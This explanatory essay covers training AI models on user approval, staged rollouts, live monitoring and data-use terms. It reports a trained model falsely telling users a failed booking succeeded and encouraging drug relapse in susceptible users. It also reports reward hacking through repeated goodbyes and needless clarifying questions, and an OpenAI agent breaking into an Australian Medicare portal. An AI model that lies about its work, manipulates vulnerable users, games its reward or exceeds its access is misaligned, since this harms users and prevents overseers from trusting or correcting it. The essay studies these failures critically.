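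The researchers used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the model on this feedback and repeated the process with the new version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

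In another setting, simulated users had personal problems, such as a temptation to return to drugs. At first, all of them approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they made only 2% of users respond that way and had the rest prefer sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else sound advice.

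The average reward explains how so few users can have this effect:

average reward = 0.98 · (reward from most users) + 0.02 · (reward from susceptible users)

A model that gave everyone harmful encouragement would gain some approval from susceptible users but lose far more from the others. But if something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, the model can give that encouragement only to susceptible users, gaining their approval without losing anyone else's. In these experiments, the users' background descriptions distinguished the groups. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

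The simulated users were cruder than real people, and Williams and colleagues did not claim that they were typical. The experiment shows what training can do if even a few users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. Feedback from users who aren't vulnerable can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In Kongsilp's later simulations, polite customers thanked an agent for changing the wrong booking.

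### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has tried training on approval with real users. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and compared them in a live test:

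| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase means about 28 more for every 100,000 messages. The version with 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both trained versions did somewhat worse on safety. The claim in the paper's introduction that the method achieves this increase while maintaining helpfulness and safety is therefore too generous.

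The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. People often add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Saying goodbye did not make those conversations good, but the reward model learned only that the two went together. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to users who had not asked to stop. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

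The training setup may have made this easier. Each of the three rewards scored answers to its own set of requests, so the helpfulness reward did not score the answers that the heart reward scored. The heart reward also distinguished poorly between true and false answers. Training mainly made the model more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

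Predicted hearts worked well as a measurement. Across ten earlier models, the average prediction on a fixed set of requests correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the prediction, along with other checks, to stop releases that users would like less. But Meta had not trained any of these models directly to earn hearts, so the correlation is weaker evidence about models trained to raise the prediction, which they can do by saying goodbye to users.

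### Reward hacking in Composer

Programmers judge whether code works rather than whether a reply is comforting, but Cursor's training of Composer on their reactions also led to reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved the tool calls that Composer makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt would score −0.6 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call would effectively score 0 because Cursor discarded it. Training therefore made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely but never penalised invalid calls, which became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

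The second was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking a clarifying question was safer than making a risky edit. A good programmer asks questions when a request is unclear, but Composer began asking them to avoid edits it should have attempted. For Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, making a suggestion has a higher expected reward than doing nothing once the programmer is likely enough to accept it. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

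Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and object when it cheats. Their objections alert developers to the problem.

Users notice some failures themselves. HH lasted only a few days because users saw the flattery and mocked it in public. A programmer whose model keeps asking needless questions will also get irritated. But users' irritation helps only if the developer records it and interprets it correctly. Programmers must have seen the tasks that failed after a broken tool call, yet Cursor's software was discarding those examples. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, and doesn't mention any complaints about them. Developers can monitor simulated training in the same way, as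 Cursor did with Composer 2.

Training on approval fails when users like the fault. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that said goodbye too often. ChatGPT's users accepted GG for weeks, and many may have enjoyed it, before the more extreme HH caused an outcry. Training on approval also fails when users can't see the fault, as with the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Similarly, Composer could earn reward for code that runs correctly but has a security flaw, because a programmer who doesn't notice the flaw would keep the edit.

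A reward based on the edits users keep measures what they accepted that day, and they might want something else if they knew about a flaw in the edit. Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it assumes the developer has already solved the hard problem of finding such a reward.

### Mixing and limiting rewards

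The simplest remedy is to give approval a small weight. With the invented answers about the restaurant, any weight below one third is safe. In general, the flattering answer wins when

w > ΔQ / (ΔQ + ΔA)

where ΔQ is the honest answer's lead in quality and ΔA is the flattering answer's lead in approval. The threshold therefore differs from one question to another. If the quality score picks up only a quarter of the real difference, so that ΔQ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the threshold falls from 33% to 11%. No single weight is safe for every question unless it is zero.

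The quality score may also favour flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred answers that were more likely to distort users' beliefs or make value judgements for them. When both scores are higher for the flattering answer, changing their relative weights can't help.

Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule for future work, in which approval counts only if an answer is already helpful enough. If the restaurant answers needed a quality score of at least 0.75, the flattering one would be rejected, however much users liked it. Among answers that pass, developers could still use approval to choose between a clear explanation and a dull one. The rule prevents a large gain in approval from making up for a loss of quality, though it still depends on measuring quality correctly.

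Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the earlier example, where flattery had a lead of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.1, and the model would go on flattering 20% of the time. So the method prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy already there. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right, so the developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

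Filtering the training data can unexpectedly replace an obvious fault with a subtler one. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before training, the booking agent stopped lying about its success. Instead, it learned to get the same approval by talking users out of making the booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

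### Later outcomes, expert vetoes and sycophancy tests

OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction is sensible, but whether it helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Return visits are the easiest long-term measure, and they would have favoured both HH and the sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. In Meta's data, people whose first day included a larger share of hearts were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week, so retention would also have supported training for hearts.

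Developers would get a better measure by asking people some weeks later what they did with the advice and whether they regret it. Someone who was pleased to hear that their sister was entirely to blame may feel differently after a month without speaking to her. Few people would answer, and the results would come too late to choose this week's checkpoint. But a developer could still use them to learn which kinds of highly rated answers tend to turn out badly, and stop rewarding those answers.

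Experts can object sooner, as OpenAI's testers did with HH. A veto would have let them prevent that release, though one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. A veto also works only if the company respects it under commercial pressure, and testers can miss problems. Users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar six months after OpenAI had promised to give its testers' judgement more weight.

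Dedicated tests are easier to repeat and harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off, but an ordinary sycophancy benchmark may miss behaviour aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and many scored no worse than before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, scores before and after training did not differ. Adding general safety examples to the training improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the users who rewarded it. A developer therefore needs test conversations that resemble those it trained on, including some with users who are lonely, gullible or in distress. OpenAI's tests based on difficult real conversations are a step towards this.

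Developers also need to reduce flattery without making a model unpleasant to talk to, as some users found GPT-5. In one experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The verdict affected both, so a developer can reward a friendly tone while penalising unjustified agreement.

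## What testing on live users catches and misses

Some faults will survive training however carefully a developer designs its rewards, so most developers release a new version in stages, first to staff and volunteers, then to a small share of the public, and finally to everyone. They check complaints, error rates and usage before each step. If something goes wrong when only 1% of users have the new version, the rest never encounter the fault. Engineers call the first small group a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.

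### How small a change an A/B test can detect

A staged release can also serve as an A/B test if the developer chooses the early users at random. To compare two thumbs-down rates, p₁ and p₂, with the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection as in the earlier formula for averages, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

rated responses in each group. If the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, n is about 315,000. If users rate only one response in a hundred, each group has to receive more than 31 million responses. A rise from 2% to 3% is much easier to detect and takes about 3,800 ratings per group. A/B tests therefore reveal large, common faults quickly, but only the biggest products can use them to detect small ones.

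The formula assumes that ratings are independent, but repeated ratings from the same user are correlated, so a test usually needs more ratings than the formula gives. False alarms are also common when a developer tracks many measures. With 20 measures and a 5% significance threshold for each, an average of one will show a significant difference even if the two versions are equally good.

### Grok 4.1's silent rollout

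xAI tested Grok 4.1 on the public before announcing it. From 1 to 14 November 2025, the company sent a growing share of requests on its website, its apps and the social network X to preliminary versions of the model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), blind comparisons on this live traffic favoured the new model over the old one 64.78% of the time.

xAI didn't publish the number of comparisons, a margin of error or an explanation of who judged the answers. The lead is probably real, because even 1,000 independent comparisons would give a standard error of only 1.5 points. But the two decimal places suggest a precision that would take about 23 million comparisons.

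The result also doesn't show why people preferred the new answers, or by how much. A model could win two thirds of comparisons with slightly nicer phrasing and lose the rest because of serious mistakes. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* took the figure to mean that users found the model "more useful, accurate, or engaging", but these are very different qualities. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 for style and personality, among other things. In one of its examples, where a user misses their cat, the new model's answer is longer and warmer than the old one's and ends with a heart. That may well be a better answer, but the overall preference for Grok 4.1 doesn't show whether the model also improved in areas such as tax law.

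xAI measured factual errors separately, using real questions from users, and reported a significant fall. It gave no comparable safety result from the rollout. A preference test wouldn't have provided one, since OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o also did well with users in A/B tests.

### When Claude got worse

Live monitoring works best when a model suddenly gets worse, because regular users can compare it with how it performed the week before. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes, *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025 and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in April 2026. In both episodes, users reported faults that the company's evaluations had missed.

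| What went wrong | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to September 2025 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| A wrong setting disrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Poor word choices in some models |
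| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less intelligent work |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code |

The routing error of August 2025 shows how averages can hide a fault. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

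Suppose misrouting raised the thumbs-down rate on affected requests from 2% to 10%. If it affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would rise only to 2.064%, and an A/B test would need about 760,000 ratings per group to detect the change. If it affected 16%, about 2,500 per group would be enough. A developer that already suspected the servers could compare the two kinds directly and would need only about 130 ratings from each.

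Anthropic had benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups, but says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged model could still reach the right answer. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company noticed more complaints online but could not connect them to a particular change. It responded with tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

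Those improvements did not prevent the faults of spring 2026, which were in the software around the model, not in the servers. The first was a deliberate trade-off rather than a bug. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company thought users would accept this, but many didn't. The tests had measured intelligence and speed, but not which of the two customers cared about more. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change, so a developer that looked only at behaviour might have concluded that they liked it.

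Code reviews by people and software, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff all missed the reasoning bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. The instruction on length had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Complaints prompted a wider investigation, but engineers used a benchmark to locate the fault. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found that scores on one evaluation had dropped by 3%.

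These are Anthropic's own accounts, though the company had little reason to exaggerate how much its tests had missed. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. But both times it was slow to recognize the problem from complaints, because at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* nine days before Anthropic explained them. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that programmers need information during an incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. Its description of seven weeks of silent deterioration is a little unfair, since Anthropic had announced the change in reasoning effort inside the product.

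Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also gradually roll out any changes that might make the model less intelligent, with "soak periods" to watch for problems before continuing.

Developers can also look for problems that users only hint at. OpenAI had AI models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its Model Spec. However, some breaches seemed imperceptible to users, so developers can use mood to choose which conversations to inspect, but they won't find every fault that way.

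### Harms too rare to show up

A developer may watch thousands of conversations, see no serious harm and conclude that the model is safe. How much does that record prove? If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

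(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a harm never appears in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without the harm, the bound is still one in a thousand. To lower it to one in a million, the developer needs about three million conversations without the harm.

Even a harm that occurs in only one in a million conversations would occur 100 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. Sampling 1% of that product's traffic could yield three million conversations in three days. A company with 10,000 conversations a day would need most of a year to collect that many, even if it used all of its traffic.

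Recognising the harm is the harder problem. If monitoring catches only one case in ten, the upper bound becomes 30/n and the developer needs 30 million conversations. If monitoring can't recognise the harm at all, no number of conversations is enough. Users may not report it either, since a criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to complain. Early users may also differ from later ones. A fault that appears only in Portuguese won't show up in a release limited to English speakers.

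Testing before release has an advantage in finding rare failures, because testers can create rare situations deliberately. A red team might try several hundred ways of getting a model to help with a poison and find in a day a weakness that ordinary use would expose once in a million conversations.

### Harms that come later or fall on someone else

A two-week test can't detect a harm that takes a month to develop. For example, a student who has a model write every essay may be delighted with it until they struggle to write in an exam without it. Developers could keep a small random group of users on the old version for months and compare the two groups later, but the results would come too late to stop the release.

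Feedback also comes from the people using the model, who may not be the ones it harms. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 let fans make videos of their favourite anime characters, which many wanted to do. More thumbs-up ratings from fans could not have revealed the problem, because the objections came from a Japanese trade association representing animators and game companies (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it had put guardrails in place to stop people generating well-known characters without the copyright owners' consent.

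Agents increase this risk because they act on other people's systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, but the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. Many of the agents were in training or testing, so no customer could notice the problem.

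An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency didn't notice the email until the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

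Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly. SiliconANGLE reported in September that OpenAI said neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

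*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI, found further agent activity on government sites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. A developer that relies on its own users for warnings also needs a way to hear from people like the operators of those sites, who may not know which company's model they are dealing with.

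The incidents also complicate the advice to test more before release, because the testing affected outsiders. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Blocking access protects other people's websites but makes the tests less like real use.

### Whether the public should take part in the test

OpenAI releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and improves the safeguards for the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, argues for this approach on the premise that AI improves gradually. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, then experience with one model is the best preparation for the next, and society has time to adapt. A company that didn't release its models would have to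 anticipate every problem without seeing how the public uses them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a newer example. Staff were using a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," but found that doing better on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

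That is good evidence for limited, monitored use, but much weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because only OpenAI's staff had access. The monitoring of OpenAI's agents also had gaps. When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the Medicare breach was already a month old, and the first known internal record of the breach dates from three weeks later.

Critics object that the public bears the risk while the company gets most of the benefit. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill in 2023, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared OpenAI to a drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems to learn about them. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective in trials with informed volunteers before they can sell it, and Mizrahi would put the same burden of proof on AI companies.

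The comparison with drug trials is strongest on consent, because volunteers know they are in a trial, whereas xAI called its rollout of Grok 4.1 "silent". It is weaker on detecting harm, because trials can miss rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a serious side effect, the rule of three shows that the trial still can't rule out one that affects 1 in 2,000 people. Regulators therefore continue to monitor drugs after approval, as Mizrahi acknowledges. His proposal would also require live monitoring of AI models, but only after developers had shown that a model passed controlled tests.

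Nolan (2025) reports further objections in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, pointed out that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. Experience with one model is a poor guide to the next if the next can do something entirely new.

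Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accepts iterative deployment but disputes how the company justifies it. OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2, a 2019 model it initially withheld, to an outdated belief that AI would advance in one sudden leap. Brundage, who worked on that release, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

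Much of this dispute depends on whether a mistake can be undone. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and most users were unharmed, but it can't withdraw instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them, or a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Learning from live use makes sense for faults of tone, speed or convenience, where the damage is usually small and reversible, but not as the first test for harms that would be severe and permanent.

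### Limited release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists options between keeping a model in the laboratory and giving it to everyone: gradual release, restricted access, and access only through the developer's own servers, which lets the developer monitor use and withdraw the model. It also recommends that developers document their reasons for going ahead. OpenAI's March 2025 statement also allows for restricting a risky model to trusted users or constrained environments.

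Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Releasing a model first to chosen organisations gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The developer learns less about misuse, because those organisations have good reasons to behave well. It also can't learn how the model affects teenagers or people in distress if none of them have access. The developer still has to test for those problems separately, with red teams, simulated users or the replayed conversations that OpenAI uses in Deployment Simulation.

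### Safety reports for a model that keeps changing

Trager's small, frequent updates suit iterative deployment, but they make safety reports go out of date faster. A system card describes particular versions of a model at launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* explains that OpenAI set up its Safety Evaluations Hub in 2025 partly for this reason. OpenAI promised to update the results periodically. A product can also change without any new training. In April 2026, a new default setting and two sentences in a system prompt made Anthropic's Claude Code noticeably worse.

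A developer that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, has little time to study any one version. If a checkpoint handles 300,000 conversations before it is replaced and none of them shows a harm, the developer can rule out only harms that occur more than once in 100,000 conversations. Combining data from several checkpoints gives a tighter bound, but only if the updates haven't changed the rate of harm, which is what the developer wants to check.

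European law treats these updates as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, explains that this covers whatever the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, including fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick notes that those obligations cover only the modification.

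The original provider still has duties after an update. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was written by groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to monitor a model after release and to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout its life. They must fully assess its risks before release and again later under certain conditions, but they may reuse earlier results that still apply. They should also consider the software around the model, as far as they can foresee it.

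The Code is voluntary, and developers may use other means to show that they comply with the Act. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

Under the Code, an update doesn't automatically require a full new assessment. Much depends on the trigger points, which developers choose and have to justify. If a developer tests only for large changes, many small ones can accumulate unnoticed. For example, if it accepts any checkpoint whose safety score is at most 0.1 points below its predecessor's, the score could fall by 3 points over 30 updates without a failed test. Comparing each checkpoint with the last fully assessed version as well would reveal the decline. The Code also allows developers to set trigger points by elapsed time or the amount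 of additional training.

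## Who holds the usage data, and on what terms

A developer can monitor and train on only the conversations that its terms allow it to keep. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. They excluded business customers' conversations unless the customer agreed to their use. Cursor makes a similar distinction for code. The table gives Cursor's terms as of 2026 and the other three companies' terms as of late 2025.

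| Product | Training on personal accounts | How to refuse | How long the company keeps data | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | Off by default |
| Claude (Anthropic) | The user chooses, with "on" preselected | Change the privacy setting | Five years with permission to train, 30 days without | Off by default |
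| Gemini (Google) | On by default for adults | Turn off activity history | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that staff review | Off by default in Workspace |
| Cursor | On when Privacy Mode is off | Turn on Privacy Mode | As long as Cursor needs the data | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

Of the first three companies, Anthropic was the last to adopt this approach. Until August 2025 it did not normally train on consumer chats unless the user sent feedback or a safety system flagged the conversation. It then asked existing users to decide by 8 October whether to allow training on new and resumed chats. The choice also covered Claude Code sessions on personal plans, which many freelancers use for paid work. Anthropic cited the time it takes to develop a model as its reason for keeping the data for five years. If a user later withdraws permission, their new chats won't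 be used for training, but models already trained on their old chats will not change.

Cursor's terms are harder to follow. Its *Privacy Policy* rules out training on what users type or what the model returns unless a security review flags it, the user reports it, or the user has explicitly agreed. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, as of June 2026, turning Privacy Mode off lets the company train on prompts, code and editing actions. Someone who never changed the setting may or may not have explicitly agreed, depending on what the editor showed them when they signed up. In mid-2025, Equal Experts' *Cursor* noted that users of the free and Pro plans had to turn Privacy Mode on themselves.

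The terms also change often. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, compared Cursor's June overview with a version dated 15 July. The June version allowed Cursor to share prompts with a model's provider when the user selected that model, but a footnote exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025. Cursor deleted both the sentence allowing this sharing and the footnote. The practical effect is unclear, because users with older accounts lost a written exemption from a kind of sharing that the page no longer mentioned.

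It isn't always clear what a privacy setting covers. Cursor's *Privacy and data* confirms that Privacy Mode works for Grok 4.5 as it does for any other model. But Cursor doesn't say whether the setting also stops xAI from training on data from Grok Bot, a separate assistant. It says only that Grok Bot has its own data flows.

### The work that developers can't train on

An accountant's corrections to a spreadsheet are excellent evidence of what a model got wrong, but if the accountant's firm has a business account, the developer normally can't train on them. Companies insist on this with good reason, since they may owe their clients confidentiality and don't want a competitor's model trained on their work.

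Other makers of programming tools follow the same pattern. JetBrains turns data sharing off by default on every licence except its non-commercial one, and employees can share detailed data about their code only if their company's administrator allows it. Small businesses may struggle to get this protection. In *Data privacy for commercial use*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer describes planning to sell software built with Google's Antigravity editor. The programmer understood the terms to exclude Workspace accounts from training, but found that Antigravity didn't yet accept those accounts.

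These defaults can greatly distort the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that businesses account for 70 of every 100 sessions and individuals for 30, and that 5% of the business sessions and 60% of the individual ones are available for training. The developer can then train on 3.5 business sessions and 18 individual ones. Businesses supply about 16% of this data, despite accounting for 70% of sessions, and the rest comes from individuals such as students, hobbyists and freelancers.

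Developers can still learn something from the excluded work. Some customers will opt in, perhaps for a discount or because they want the model to get better at their kind of task. Zed, another code editor, asks for permission one conversation at a time, and may store a conversation only if the user rates a response in it. This gives users close control, but the data has the same selection bias as any set of ratings.

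Aggregate statistics reveal less about each customer. A developer that counts failed tool calls can learn that its model often breaks spreadsheets without seeing any customer's spreadsheet, but it then has to make its own spreadsheets to find out why. A developer can also train a separate copy of a model on one customer's documents. That customer gets a model that follows its house style, but other customers benefit only if it lets the developer use what was learned.

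Fault reports are often the most useful of these sources, because the user has already found the problem. They can also reveal more than the user intended. Cursor's policy allows the company to store the entire exchange when someone gives feedback, so a lawyer who clicks thumbs-down on one badly drafted clause may send the whole contract. It would be safer for the lawyer to reproduce the fault in an invented contract, but that takes longer.

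### Removing names is not enough

Developers often promise to remove personal details before they train on users' work. This does little to protect a supermarket's pricing formula in code, or a manufacturer's plans for an unreleased engine in a presentation, because the valuable part of such a file may contain no names.

Ordinary details can also identify a company in combination. Suppose a contract with the names removed concerns a Danish manufacturer that has just opened a factory in Poland and lost its chief executive in March. If there are 200 Danish manufacturers of that size, one in 20 has a new Polish factory and one in 50 has lost its chief executive, the expected number that match by chance is

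200 × (1/20) × (1/50) = 0.2

assuming the two events are independent. A company that does match is therefore probably the only one, and anyone who follows the industry could name it.

Confidential code can also get into training data by accident. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the model's training data included an old snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which the company removed for later models. A company that accidentally trains on its own code could also fail to filter out all of its customers' code. Models can then reproduce material from their training data, as several did with SWE-bench Verified.

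Data can leave a user's computer before any rule about training applies. *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, by Gergely Orosz, describes such a case in xAI's command-line tool in the summer of 2026.

Data protection law covers only part of this problem, because it protects people but not companies' secrets. In the European Union, a developer that trains on conversations containing personal data needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One basis is consent, which requires an active choice, so a preselected option doesn't count. Another is the developer's "legitimate interests". According to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a developer relying on this basis must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that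 people's rights and interests don't outweigh it. That last requirement depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data.

A conversation may include information about people other than the user. If a manager asks a chatbot how to handle an employee's illness, the manager's consent doesn't cover the employee, who probably doesn't know the conversation took place. If the developer relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, the employee has a right to object, but can't exercise it without knowing about the conversation.

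The Board also said that a developer can call a model anonymous only after showing that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Storing weights instead of documents doesn't automatically make a model anonymous. Replacing names with codes isn't enough either, because data still counts as personal if someone could link it back to a person using additional information.

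### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

These terms became commercially important in 2026, when SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. In February, SpaceX had acquired xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI. In April, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and got an option to buy the company.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes Cursor as a source of valuable data on developers' interactions, including "coding generation prompts, iteration cycles, and software architecture decisions". SpaceX expected access to this data to improve the training of its models, including Grok. It also valued programming data because programming offers fast feedback and verifiable results.

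We can't infer from the price what SpaceX thought the data was worth, because it was also buying a popular product, a research team and a way to sell Grok to programmers. If SpaceX had walked away, it would have owed Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. By the time it had to decide, completing the purchase therefore cost only $50 billion more than abandoning it. According to the reporters Shah and Kalia, SpaceX paid entirely in shares.

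Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 14 August, although in July Axios had described Cursor as already acquired. The date matters because Grok 4.5 came out in July, while the two companies were still separate. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) discloses supplemental training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve coding and agentic performance. Cursor describes this data as trillions of tokens showing how developers work and how agents interact with their tools.

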